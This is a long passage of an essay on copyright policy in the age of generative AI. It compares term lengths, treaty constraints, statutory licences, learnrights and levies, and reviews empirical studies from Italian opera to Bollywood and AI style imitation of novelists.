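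A drawback of renewable copyright is that the renewed books are the ones people most want to read and build on. Renewal fees also reduce what creators earn. *A better copyright system?* (Yuan, 2006) used a simulation to compare a copyright that owners could renew forever for a fee with a fixed term. Within a certain range, the renewable copyright did better than a fixed term that was too long, but it did worse than a well-chosen fixed term because the fee distorted creators' decisions. The best fixed term in the simulation was far shorter than life plus 70 years. Renewals are therefore most useful to a legislature that doubts it can choose the right number of years.

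Hopenhayn and Mitchell (1999) describe a related idea for patents, in which each inventor chooses from a menu of combinations of breadth and length. A similar menu for copyright could let the novelist take a few years of broad protection and the biographer a longer, narrower term.

### What the treaties allow

The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, sets minimum terms for its members, which include nearly every country. Most works must stay under copyright for at least the author's life plus 50 years. Members may protect films for as little as 50 years from release, and photographs and applied art for as little as 25 years from when they were made. The treaty also bars members from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. The TRIPS agreement of 1994 brought most of these rules into world trade law, so a country that breaks them can face trade sanctions.

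These rules stop Congress from replacing the present copyright with a broad seven-year right. Congress also could not reduce protection in later years to a ban on exact copies, because Berne guarantees rights over translations and adaptations. Members may make exceptions only for special cases that do not interfere with the normal sale of the work or unreasonably harm the author.

The treaty's minimums protect foreign works, and countries may treat their own authors less generously. American law already requires owners of American works, but not foreign ones, to register before they sue. Congress could therefore give only American authors a short term, though it seems very unlikely to put them at that disadvantage. Congress might also be able to require renewal for the last 20 years of the American term, which exceed the treaty minimum.

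Countries may protect more than Berne requires, so adding a right is easier than removing one. But Berne's ban on formalities also applies to the additional rights that a country's copyright law gives authors, so a broad right in the Copyright Act might have to cover foreign authors without registration. The EU's design and database rights, which are separate from copyright, suggest a way around this. A separate law could probably require registration and set its own short term.

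However, adding a broad right without shortening copyright is a worse deal for the public than the one in the economic models, where the inventor gives up years in exchange for breadth. If Congress kept the 110-year copyright and added a seven-year right against imitators, for seven years readers would lose imitations that are lawful now. They would gain only if the extra income led to more books that they valued.

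Congress could restore the exchange by making it voluntary. An author could choose between ordinary copyright and a few years of broad protection, after which the work would enter the public domain. Berne forbids a country to impose a short term on foreign authors, but it probably does not stop an author from trading rights away. If imitations would take 70% of the novelist's income under ordinary copyright, she would do better with any broad right longer than about three years and four months. An author who expected to lose only 10% would want at least 21 and a half years. At a term of seven years, the writers who took the offer would mostly be those whom imitation hurts most, and their books would enter the public domain about a century earlier than they do now. Authors would have less choice if publishers, who often control the rights, decided for them.

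A right adopted in one country would also stop imitations only in that country. Wright (2005), in *Optimal Global Patent Design*, models two countries that each choose their own patents, and finds that both choose protection that is too weak globally. A country bears all the harm from its own broad right, through higher prices and missing imitations, while readers everywhere benefit from the additional books.

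## The case for paying creators without changing the length

Supporters of paying creators think that changing the length of copyright would not solve the main problem. The developer of a large AI model wants to train it on millions of works and cannot bargain with every owner. Suppose that finding an owner and agreeing terms costs the developer $200 a book, and that each book adds $50 to the value of the model. The developer would make no deals, even if authors would accept $20 a book. Cutting the term from 110 years to 14 would free the older books, but the developer would still need permission for all the recent ones. A law that let developers train without permission but required them to pay creators would avoid these negotiations without changing the term.

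### A model in which nobody can bargain

The economist Joshua Gans compares rules for training in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A working paper version, Gans (2024), sets out the algebra. The model has many creators, each with a separate audience, and one AI company. Training on creators' works lowers the company's costs, but it also lets some customers get a work, or an imitation of it, from the AI without paying the creator. Gans calls this leakage. Events happen in this order:

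1. The government chooses a rule for training.
2. Creators decide how much to invest in their works, and the company decides how much to invest in its AI. Nobody knows yet how much leakage each creator will suffer.
3. The leakage becomes known.
4. Creators and the company set prices, and customers buy.

Under full copyright, the company faces such heavy damages that it leaves the works out. Creators keep their income, but the AI is worse. Without protection, the company trains on everything, and creators invest less because they expect to lose sales. In Gans's worked example, no protection is better than full copyright when

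γ > *L*²/(2(1−*L*))

where *L* is the average leakage and γ (gamma) measures how much the works reduce the company's costs. If leakage takes 70% of creators' income, γ has to exceed about 0.8. That is a low bar, since it means that training on the works lets the company reach the same quality for about 6% less. At any level of leakage, a saving of 11% would be enough. (These conversions are not in Gans.) The bar is low because the example makes the AI product worth eight times as much to society as all the creative works together, so the inequality is more useful for its logic than for its numbers.

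Gans then proposes a rule that works better than both. The company may train on everything, and a creator whose leakage exceeds a threshold can claim the lost profit. If imitations take 70% of the novelist's income, the company owes her about $69,000 over the life of the book. She has as much reason to write as she would if she could block the imitations, and readers still get cheap mysteries. The threshold avoids the expense of lawsuits over trivial harm. The rule fails if total damages exceed what the company earns, or if measuring each creator's loss costs too much.

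The same reasoning explains why the law lets human teachers learn from textbooks. A teacher who learned economics from textbooks takes few sales from those books, so a rule against learning from them would do more harm than good.

Licensing can work for a small model, such as a tool built around one publisher's archive, because the developer knows whom to ask and both sides can see what the material contributes. Gans reports that copyright protection can be desirable in this case, especially if the developer agrees on terms before training the model.

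### Four rules in the European Parliament's study

The European Parliament briefing that reported creators cutting their output also contains a policy model. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, starts from the difference between the stock of existing works and the flow of new ones. Paying for the stock cannot bring any of it into being, as the economists in the Eldred case said of extending old copyrights. AI gets stale without new works, though, so society has a reason to pay for the flow. In the model, the value of AI to its users is

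*A* = *σ*^2.88 · *D* · *μ*^0.5

*D* is the stock of works, and *σ* (sigma) is the share of it that developers can use. *μ* (mu) is the flow of new works relative to the flow needed to replace outdated ones, and cannot exceed 1. Because of the exponent on *σ*, losing 2% of the works cuts the value of AI by nearly 6%. The study assumes that the missing works are not a random sample.

| Rule for training | Works a developer can use | Payment to creators | Total benefit a year |
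|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All but those whose owners object | None | $73.9 billion |
| Licensing market | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
| Statutory licence | All | A rate set by a regulator | $98.8 billion |

Under an exception, developers can use every work without paying creators. Peukert uses an estimate from a photo-sharing site that creators then supply about 21% fewer works, which lowers *A* by about 11% and total benefit by about a fifth. An opt-out does worse because it also shrinks the stock of works developers can use, and creators are still not paid. In a licensing market, creators are paid, but developers can use fewer works and spend more on clearing rights. Under a statutory licence, developers can use every work and pay a royalty just high enough to restore the flow of new works.

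Creators would do far better in the licensing market, which leaves them with about $32 billion a year after their costs, compared with about $3 million under the statutory licence. Users gain nearly $42 billion from the switch to a statutory licence, because they fund most of the payments. Peukert acknowledges this and argues that paying creators more than is needed to keep them creating only raises prices. That follows if the goal is total welfare, but creators have little reason to support the statutory licence.

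By the study's figures, the best royalty would have developers pay about $2.4 billion on sales of about $4.7 billion, or roughly half, though the study calls this royalty modest. The price of AI would roughly double. This does little harm in the model because users value AI at many times what they pay, so few of them stop using it.

Peukert stresses that these numbers are illustrations. Some of the inputs are weak. The cost of a new work is based on an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011, which is no guide to the cost of a novel. The exponent on *μ* is also a judgment. Peukert notes that news goes out of date much faster than literature. A smaller exponent would fit novels better and weaken the case for paying novelists to keep AI up to date.

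### Learnrights and levies

Other proposals keep the payment but change who sets it. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright*, presents it as a seventh exclusive right in copyright law, with market-set fees. According to MIT Sloan, creators would register their works and AI companies would buy licences. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* adds that the right would not apply to human learning, so a writer could still type out Hemingway's stories to learn from them, as Joan Didion did.

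A register would make owners easier to find, but the learnright would still depend on millions of agreements. Pasquale and his co-authors predict that a healthy market would develop. The main evidence against this prediction is that only about 7 in 10,000 rightsholders opted in to one large set of training images, according to Peukert. But nobody paid those owners, so participation in a paid scheme would presumably be higher.

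A levy is a charge on AI companies' sales, which a public body or collecting society distributes to creators. (A collecting society licenses works for many owners and shares out the proceeds.) European countries have long charged similar levies on blank tapes and copying devices. Senftleben's *Win-Win* (2025) combines free training with payment to authors, and CEPA's *EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI* proposes replacing the EU's opt-out with a legal right to payment for generative AI. An earlier study for the European Parliament suggested either a collective licence or a levy on AI outputs, according to The Global Legal Post's *‘Blistering’ EU report calls for copyright reform*. A developer could avoid a fee for training by training the model in another country, but could not avoid a levy on sales that way.

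In 2026, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia published a framework for creators called Copyright Plus. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presents it as a fairer deal that does not turn back the clock on AI. In *Artists need copyright plus in the age of AI*, the legal scholar Kathy Bowrey explains the name by noting that copyright owners are owed a licence, but the artists who made the works often are not the owners. Australia has no law protecting a person's image, voice or likeness, and an AI remix of licensed material will probably not infringe the artist's moral rights.

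In *How to Update EU and US Copyright Regimes in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper from Columbia University's Initiative for Policy Dialogue, Schiffrin, Carlini and Menéndez examine ways to value news content and where negotiations between publishers and AI companies stand. They note several proposals for levies that would go to authors and say it is unclear which, if any, governments will adopt.

### What governments have done

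Australia's government has considered most of these options within a year. In October 2025 it rejected an exception for AI training. It then studied a statutory licence, a scheme run by a collecting society, and voluntary licences, according to *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025). In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called training without the artist's control "theft". That month, AI companies proposed a fund for creative workers, as So (2026) reports in *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* describes a version that would pair the fund with a training permit.

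By September the press was reporting that ministers might allow AI training on local works after all. News Media Alliance (2026), in a joint letter with other rightsholder groups, objects to a reported "safe harbor" for developers that pay into a fund or sign a set number of deals, warning that this would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. On November 24, a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, notes that the committee did not say how the payment would work. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

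The European Parliament has not followed Peukert's advice so far. Baker Botts' *EU Committee on Legal Affairs Issues Report on Generative AI and Copyright* reports that Parliament's resolution of March 10, 2026 supports voluntary licensing, a structured opt-out, and a presumption that developers used protected works unless they show otherwise. Jones Day's *Navigating Copyright in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the French Senate passed a bill with a similar presumption on April 8. Britain published a report in March, but *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* (Morrow, 2026) describes British law as unchanged. By early December 2026, neither the EU, France, nor Britain had enacted a statutory licence or levy for AI training.

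Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way* (2025) comments that neither AI companies nor copyright owners are asking for a statutory licence. The Australian technology industry's association, AIIA (2025), opposes statutory licensing because it might deter investment. For the same reason, it opposes extended collective licensing, which lets a collecting society license the works of non-members too, usually with a right to withdraw. Screenrights, an Australian collecting society, supports extended collective licensing. Its member survey (Screenrights, 2025) found that those open to licensing works to AI developers often lacked the resources or ability to do it. Screenrights has an interest in such a scheme because collecting societies would run it, but the finding fits Gans's assumption that individual bargaining is impractical.

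### Setting the rate

A regulator would have to choose the royalty rate without knowing how much creators respond to money, the same unknown that limits Pollock's estimate of the best term. Peukert shows that a royalty slightly below the best rate does more harm than one slightly above it. A rate that is too low leaves too few new works, and the loss grows in proportion to the error. When the rate is too high, the loss grows with the square of the error, so a small error does little harm. The regulator should therefore err on the high side. This advice is sound within the model, but it assumes that the regulator already knows roughly where the best rate lies.

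Voluntary deals offer some guidance on how much to pay creators. By September 2025, AI developers had signed agreements worth at least $300 million with content owners. But unsettled lawsuits influenced those prices, and large publishers signed many of the deals.

Gans and Peukert would also pay different amounts. Gans would repay the creator's whole loss, while Peukert would pay only enough to keep works coming. In the earlier example, where AI cuts the novelist's costs but imitators take 70% of her income, she needs only $450 more to keep writing, while full damages would be $69,000. A biographer with the same sales, whose costs AI doesn't cut, would need an extra $60,450. No single royalty rate suits both, and a regulator has no reliable way to tell which authors are close to giving up.

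### Who receives the money

Even with a well-chosen rate, a scheme would have to decide how to divide the fund. Researchers often cannot trace an AI output to particular training works, so the scheme would need a proxy for each work's contribution. The French presumption would help show that a developer used a book, but not how much the book contributed.

Suppose a book fund pays out $100 million a year.

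- If it divides the money by copies sold, and readers buy 500 million books a year, each copy earns 20 cents. The novelist gets $400 for her 2,000 copies, compared with the $7,000 that imitations cost her in the first year. Worse, if imitations cut her sales to 600 copies, her payment falls to $120, unless other authors lose as much.
- If it divides the money equally among a million titles, each title earns $100. Someone who puts out a thousand thin books, with just enough human editing to qualify, collects about $100,000.

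Basing payments on sales before AI would avoid both problems, but it would reward books that already exist and give nothing to first-time authors. Payments based on reading surveys or library loans might work better, though they would also favor established authors.

Administration also takes a share. The 19 European collecting societies for which Peukert found figures spent an average of 10.1% on overhead, though the sample leans towards large societies in Western Europe and the average elsewhere may be different. Publishers then take their part, and Peukert cites research suggesting that they and other intermediaries capture much of the money from copyright. If a contract gives the publisher half, an author gets about 45 cents of each dollar a developer pays.

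The earlier Parliament study recommended a right to payment that authors cannot waive, which would stop publishers from requiring authors to give it up in their contracts. That seems essential if the aim is to keep people writing. Without it, publishers could collect most of the money for works whose authors have no reason to notice the scheme exists.

### Paying for training or for imitation

A fee for training differs from a payment for lost sales, though proposals often treat them as the same. A developer that owed money only for the books it trained on could avoid paying a mystery novelist by leaving hers out, and its model could still write mysteries much like hers.

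Gans's damages rule covers imitation in principle, since leakage includes imitations as well as copies. But in the model, a creator whose work stays out of the training data suffers no leakage. That fits a book that the AI can partly reproduce, but not a crowded genre, where a novelist would have to prove that her book in particular caused the loss. Peukert thinks that large losses from direct copying are unlikely. He notes that getting the first *Harry Potter* book out of a model would take at least 17 minutes and about $30, while a used copy sells for under $2. This is good evidence about copying, but it doesn't cover a reader who asks for a new story about a school for wizards.

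A levy on all AI sales handles imitation better, since developers pay no matter what they trained on. But it is the crudest tool, because most of it would fall on uses that take no readers from authors, such as fixing spreadsheets and planning holidays. A higher levy on products that mainly generate fiction, music or images would be fairer, but general chatbots write fiction too.

Payment also doesn't make good books easier to find among machine-made ones, so a $100 cheque would do little to help unknown writers if the main harm to them is that readers never come across their work.

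### Why payments need an end date

Advocates of payment usually leave the copyright term as it is, but they still have to decide how long the fund should pay for each work. If payments under the statutory licence last as long as copyright, the novelist and her heirs would collect for 110 years, and other creators would also collect for their full terms. A fund with a fixed budget would then have to divide its money among more than a century of books.

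The table shows what that does to the incentive to write. It assumes that the fund stays the same size, that authors publish the same number of books every year, and that each covered book gets an equal share. Under those assumptions a book collects the same total whatever the period, but the money arrives at different times. (These figures are a new calculation, at the usual 6% discount rate.)

| Years a book draws on the fund | Value on publication of each $1,000 it will collect |
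|---|---|
| 7 | $845 |
| 14 | $704 |
| 28 | $508 |
| 110 | $160 |

A fund that pays for 14 years gives authors more than four times the incentive of one that pays for 110 years, at no extra cost to AI companies. The advantage shrinks if the fund grows, and it would vanish if the fund grew by 6% a year, but the fund could not grow at close to that rate for a century.

The declining usefulness of old training data supports the same conclusion. Peukert estimates that the data behind a language model loses half its usefulness in three to five years. With a four-year half-life, a book would keep about 9% of its training value after 14 years. Even with a ten-year half-life, at the slow end of what studies of scientific citations suggest, it would keep about 38%. Peukert also suggests that a licence could cover only future works, which would leave disputes over existing works to the courts.

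Once a short payment period ended, training would have to become free, while ordinary copyright went on blocking copies and adaptations. If owners instead regained the power to refuse in year 15, developers would have to negotiate over old books one at a time, which is the problem the licence was meant to solve. Rightsholders would probably challenge free training under the treaties. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) already argues, in a letter to Albanese, that Australia's options would break its treaty obligations, even though a paid licence interferes with owners' rights less than free use does.

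Payment also shortens the best copyright term, because an author who can count on money from the fund depends less on one more year of exclusive sales. Suppose the fund pays each author twice the book's first-year income, or $20,000 for the novelist. Adding that payment to the revenue in Pollock's 2008 formula, with his other default values unchanged, lowers the best term from about 16 years to about 14. A larger payment would lower it further.

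## Do creators make more when copyright is longer or stronger?

All four views depend on how many more works people create when they expect to earn more. Pollock had to assume that this response, the supply elasticity, was about 1. Other researchers have studied cases where protection suddenly became longer, stronger or weaker. Such a change alters what creators earn, which in turn affects how much they create. Some of the studies cover only one of these two steps.

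### Italian opera before and after copyright

The best evidence that copyright brings more works comes from *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020), which studies opera in Italy at a time when only some states had copyright. Lombardy and Venetia came under French control early enough to adopt France's copyright law in 1801. States that France took over after 1804 received its new civil code, which did not include copyright. Whether a state had copyright therefore depended on when Napoleon's army won, not on how much its people cared about opera. An earlier version of the study covers 2,598 operas that premiered in eight states between 1770 and 1900.

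After 1801, the states with copyright produced significantly more new operas than the states without it. Their operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and by how long theatres kept performing them. When states later lengthened their copyrights, Giorcelli and Moser found much weaker evidence of any benefit.

The opera study may overstate the effect of copyright, because composers moved to the states that offered it. Some of the extra operas in Lombardy may be ones they would otherwise have written elsewhere in Italy. Lunney gives the study little weight in today's debates for a weaker reason, that a rival who copied a score still had to hire an orchestra and singers, rehearse, and find a theatre. A theatre had those costs whichever opera it staged, but staging one without permission saved it the composer's fee, which copyright let the composer demand.

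### Longer terms for films

Png and Wang (2016), in *Copyright law and the supply of creative work*, studied film production in 23 rich countries between 1991 and 2005. Nineteen of them lengthened copyright during the period, at different times, so Png and Wang could compare countries that had just extended their terms with countries that had not. They found no statistically robust evidence that longer terms increased film production, or that a European directive on rental rights did so in the 17 countries where they tested it. Because films earn money for a long time, they expected that if longer terms increased output in any industry, they would do so in film. They concluded that the lack of an effect makes the case for copyright law look weak.

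That conclusion goes too far, because a term extension is a poor test of copyright as a whole. Suppose a film's term rises from 50 to 70 years after release. If its income falls 5% a year and the discount rate is 6%, the extra 20 years raise the film's value by about 0.4%. With a supply elasticity of 1, a country that makes 100 films a year would then make one more every two or three years, too small a change to distinguish from normal variation in film output. Even if the film's income never fell, its value would rise by only about 4%.

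Png and Wang's result does count against very high elasticities. An elasticity of 50, roughly what Pollock's formula needs to justify an 80-year term, would have meant about 21 extra films for every 100. Earlier studies disagreed with each other. Copyright Evidence's *Png (2006)*, which summarizes an earlier review by Png, mentions a study of American registrations that found no effect from longer terms and a study of several countries that found substantial increases in film production.

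### What authors and readers got from the 1814 Act

Under the Statute of Anne, British copyright lasted 14 years, plus another 14 if the author was still alive. The Copyright Act of 1814 extended this to 28 years for every book, or the rest of the author's life if that was longer. MacGarvie and Moser (2015), in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, collected publishers' payments to 105 authors for 207 works of fiction between 1800 and 1829. The table gives the median payment per title in pounds of 1800, when a working man earned about £24 a year.

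| | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 |
|---|---|---|
| All titles | £84 | £166 |
| All titles except Walter Scott's | £83 | £132 |
| Titles with a lump sum | £112 | £362 |
| Titles with a share of profits only | £48 | £46 |

Payments clearly rose, but the added years can hardly be the main reason. The typical author was about 43 and could expect to live another 29 years or so, barely longer than the 28 years the old law allowed. For a 25-year-old novelist who lived 40 years after publishing, the term rose from 28 years to 40. That made her copyright worth about 4% more at the usual rates, or about 12% more if her book's income never fell. Yet MacGarvie and Moser found that average lump sums to authors under 30 rose fivefold, though they had only ten such titles.

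Strumpf (2015), in *Comment on "Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship"*, accepted the figures but called this pattern a puzzle, since very few books sold in any quantity after 28 years. He suggested that publishers may have overpaid young authors in the hope of getting their later books. There is also no comparison group, so payments could have risen because of other changes after 1814, such as the end of the wars with France and the huge success of Scott, whose first novel came out that year. The figures for profit-sharing support this doubt, because authors who took half the profits should also have gained if longer copyright had made books much more profitable. MacGarvie and Moser suggest that publishers shared profits on riskier books, for which the later years of copyright were worth little.

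Strumpf also warned against concluding that better-paid authors wrote more, because the study did not measure output. More money can even reduce the output of someone who already has plenty. MacGarvie and Moser cite Giuseppe Verdi, who grew rich partly by exploiting copyright. He wrote 14 operas in the 1840s, seven in the 1850s and two in the 1860s, though most of the famous ones came after 1850. Higher pay can therefore attract new composers while established ones slow down, and the supply elasticity reflects the net effect.

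The effect of the 1814 Act on readers is better established. The Act lengthened copyright most for books by dead authors, from 14 years to 28. *Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) used that difference to isolate the effect of a longer term, and found that doubling the term raised prices by roughly 50%. Publishers could sell an expensive edition for longer before they brought out a cheap one. The extra 14 years also made a copyright worth about 22% more to an author, but nobody has shown how many more books that produced.

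### German science books in wartime

High prices also affect creators, because they use earlier works. In 1942 the United States seized German-owned copyrights as enemy property and then licensed American publishers to reprint German science books word for word. Each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the book again. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018), Biasi and Moser studied how often later researchers cited these books. Their sample was 283 chemistry and mathematics books, with citations from 1920 to 1970, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018).

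The reprints cost 25% less on average. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Biasi and Moser report that English-language citations to the books rose by 67% in their preferred analysis, relative to citations to Swiss science books. They estimate that each 10% price cut brought 38% more citations (43% in the working paper). Cheaper books reached less wealthy libraries, and citations rose most in the places that got the books. Biasi and Moser found the same pattern in new PhDs and in patents that used knowledge from the books.

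This is strong evidence that copyright can make later work more expensive. It does not measure incentives, because the German authors had already written their books. Scientists also usually draw a salary. Mathematicians depend on particular books far more than detective novelists do, so the effect on fiction is probably much smaller.

### What happened when music lost its protection

File sharing is the closest precedent for a sudden collapse in copyright protection. After Napster appeared in 1999, anyone with an internet connection could get a near-perfect copy of a song for free, and enforcement against millions of listeners largely failed. Lunney reports that sales of recorded music in the United States fell by $13 billion between 1999 and 2013, while concert revenue rose by only $2.8 billion. If musicians responded strongly to money, the supply of good new music should have shrunk.

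The economist Joel Waldfogel tested this in 2012 with three measures of music quality. One counted how many albums from each year appeared on critics' retrospective best-of lists. The other two used airplay and sales, adjusted for the songs' age, on the reasoning that people keep playing and buying better songs for longer. None of the three showed a fall in quality after 1999, and the airplay and sales measures showed a rise. About half a dozen studies of the period, by Waldfogel, Lunney and others, found no evidence that weaker protection reduced output, and some found that output grew in both quantity and quality.

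But making music also became much cheaper. A band that once needed a studio and a record label could record on a laptop and release its songs online. Suppose the number of albums rises in proportion to expected income and falls in proportion to cost, so that the supply elasticity is 1. If income halves and the cost of an album falls by three-quarters, twice as many albums appear. Someone who knew only about the piracy would conclude that musicians don't respond to money, but if income had held up, there would have been four times as many albums. Waldfogel recognised that falling costs may have offset the loss of revenue, so the studies show the combined effect of lower revenue and lower costs, not the supply elasticity.

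Lunney's own studies compare the music industry's revenue in one year with the amount and quality of music the next year. For 1962 to 2015, most of the regressions linked more revenue to less or worse music. But one year is a short time for a change in pay to affect who becomes a musician. The link could also arise because an unusually good year for albums raises revenue and is then followed by a more ordinary year.

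Indian film is a useful contrast because films remained expensive to make. From 1985, video recorders and cable television made it easy to watch films in India without paying. Waldfogel and the economist Rahul Telang found that film revenues, after allowing for quality, fell by a third to a half, and that the number of new films dropped markedly after decades of growth. In a 2014 draft of the study, they estimated the supply elasticity at between 0.2 and 0.7. Lunney is not fully persuaded, because output recovered after 2000 partly thanks to new shopping-mall cinemas, whose owners also profited from the shops. That is a fair objection to using the recovery as evidence, but it does not explain the earlier fall.

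Pollock's 2008 formula, with his other default values, gives a best term of about 12 years for an elasticity of 0.7 and about four years for an elasticity of 0.2. Telang and Waldfogel did not make this calculation. Evidence from one film industry is a weak basis for a law that also covers novels and software, but it is better than a guess, and it suggests a shorter term than Pollock's 15 years.

### Early years and late years

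These studies examine changes in protection at very different points in a work's life. The table shows the share of a perpetual copyright's value that each change affected, at the usual discount rates.

| Change | Years affected | Share of value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright adopted in Lombardy and Venetia (Giorcelli and Moser) | From the first year | Nearly all | More and better operas |
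| 1814 Act, authors who died early (Li and colleagues) | 15 to 28 | 17% | Prices up by about 50%; output not measured |
| 1814 Act, author who lives 40 years after publishing (MacGarvie and Moser) | 29 to 40 | 4% | Higher payments, mostly unexplained |
| Film terms raised from 50 to 70 years (Png and Wang) | 51 to 70 | 0.4% | No robust change in output |

Output clearly rose only where creators gained protection for a work's early years. This is what discounting predicts, and it is encouraging for a short copyright, since the first seven years hold 53% of the value of a perpetual one. But nobody has tested a copyright that lasts only seven years. Lombardy's lasted for the composer's life plus ten years, so the extra operas were a response to the early and later years combined. An opera that theatres revive for decades may also lose its income more slowly than a novel. The opera study therefore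 shows that some protection can matter a great deal, but the case for seven years still rests on the discounting calculation.

### Can economists settle the question?

Lunney, a law professor who also does empirical work, thinks economists who advise on policy must choose between telling the truth and having influence. Lunney's example of telling the truth is Fritz Machlup, who told the US Senate in 1958 that no economist could say with certainty whether the patent system did more good than harm. Lunney thinks the same is true of copyright. Lunney's example of seeking influence is the industry reports that count the jobs and national income in publishing, film and music. To show how little these figures prove, Lunney plots the industries' growing share of the economy against slowing American growth and calculates a loss of $30,000 per person, then calls that result meaningless too because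 rising incomes probably drove both trends.

Lunney argues that more copyright is worthwhile only if it meets three conditions. It must lead to more or better works. Those works must be worth more than the access readers lose to works that would have existed anyway. And the gain must exceed what the rest of the economy loses when people and money move into the creative industries. No study has tested the third condition.

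Theory doesn't settle the question, because different models give opposite answers. In the usual model, a market without copyright produces too few works, but in a model of superstars it can produce too many. Suppose listeners would pay $1 million a year to hear their favourite singer, and a new singer arrives whom they value at $20,000 more. She takes the whole $1 million but adds only $20,000 to what listeners enjoy, so the chance of earning that much draws too many people into singing. Sales in these industries are very unequal. Lunney cites figures showing that the top tenth of albums account for 98.5% of sales.

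Lunney adds that this inequality makes copyright a wasteful incentive. Raising the pay per stream enough to give a song with 15,000 streams an extra $1 also gives a song with a billion streams an extra $66,667. But much of that money may not be wasted, because the chance of a hit is part of what attracts people to music.

Despite these doubts, Lunney concludes that society would be better off with less copyright, since Congress has to act without certainty. The evidence is much stronger for shortening copyright than for weakening it in a work's early years. Lunney's tests are fairly easy to apply to the last 20 years of the present term, because the added incentive is too small to bring many works or to make up for what readers lose. Whether to weaken protection in a work's first years is a much harder question, on which the music studies, the opera study and the Bollywood study disagree.

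### Where imitation stayed expensive

In all these cases, the law or its enforcement changed while imitation still cost about as much as creation. A theatre in Milan that could not stage a popular opera without permission had to commission a composer to write something like it. The same copyright protects less now that AI has made imitation cheap, so adopting it today would presumably bring fewer new works than it did in Lombardy. A right that also stopped imitations would create conditions closer to those of 1801, so the opera study may be a better guide to a short, broad right than to ordinary copyright today.

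The second step, from earnings to works, should carry over better, because a novelist who loses half her income has the same reason to stop writing whether pirates or imitators took it. The Bollywood estimate is the most relevant here for works that remain expensive to make, such as films and long research-based books. For works that AI makes much cheaper, file sharing is the nearer comparison, and it shows that output can hold up when income and costs fall together. Musicians did have an advantage over authors, because a pirated song could lead listeners to buy concert tickets, while an AI-written mystery doesn't lead readers to the novelist. But the extra concert money replaced only about a fifth of the lost sales, so it can't be the main reason that music output held up.

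Researchers who repeat these studies for the AI period will learn little from counting titles, because machines will have made so many of them. Waldfogel's approach would avoid part of that problem. If readers in 2035 choose books from 2026 less often than readers in 2025 chose books from 2016, the quality of new work has probably fallen, however many titles came out. But this approach takes years to give an answer, and by then some novelists will have found other jobs.

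## How fast AI imitations take an original's revenue

The earlier examples used an invented figure for the novelist's losses, with imitations taking up to 70% of her income from the day she publishes. How much protection she needs depends on the real figure, and on whether the loss comes at once or builds up over several years. Researchers have measured how cheaply a model can imitate an author and what happens to a market when AI works enter it, but they know much less about how imitations of one book affect that book's sales.

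### What an imitation costs

Before generative AI, imitating something was only somewhat cheaper than creating it. In a 1981 survey cited in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024), imitating an invention cost about two-thirds as much as developing it.

That changed first for pictures. *Glaze* (2023) describes how anyone could tune an open image model to an artist's style with about 20 of the artist's works, in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. *AnyPattern* (2024) puts the requirement lower, at five works and less than a dollar. When researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate particular artists, software identified the right artist from the image 81% of the time, according to *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023).

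The best evidence on prose comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in those authors' styles. Three chatbots got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the style. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the author's complete works and used them to fine-tune a model, which means giving an existing model extra training on a small set of examples. Each example paired a passage with its summary, so the model learned to turn summaries into that author's prose.

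Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were the expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people were the general readers. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
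|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

The amount of training text made almost no difference, so an author with a few books is about as easy to imitate as one with many. The passages shared little wording with the originals, so they were not copies.

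Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript that long. Nearly all of the $81 is a one-time training cost, so each additional novel from the same model costs about $3.

These figures leave out the work of turning raw text into a coherent book, which may cost far more than $81. The passages were also short, and the readers did not know that a machine had written some of them. More importantly, the human passages were imitations too, so the study shows that a fine-tuned model imitates Atwood better than a talented young writer does, but not that readers would prefer the machine's version to a new book by Atwood. But the models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

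Later evidence mostly points the same way, though little of it is independent. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but AI writing in 62% of comparisons with fine-tuned ones. It uses the same design, with 28 expert writers and 50 authors, so it is not a separate replication. In a much larger blind quiz run by *The New York Times*, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and a narrower majority of 54% preferred the AI ones.

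### What happened to books

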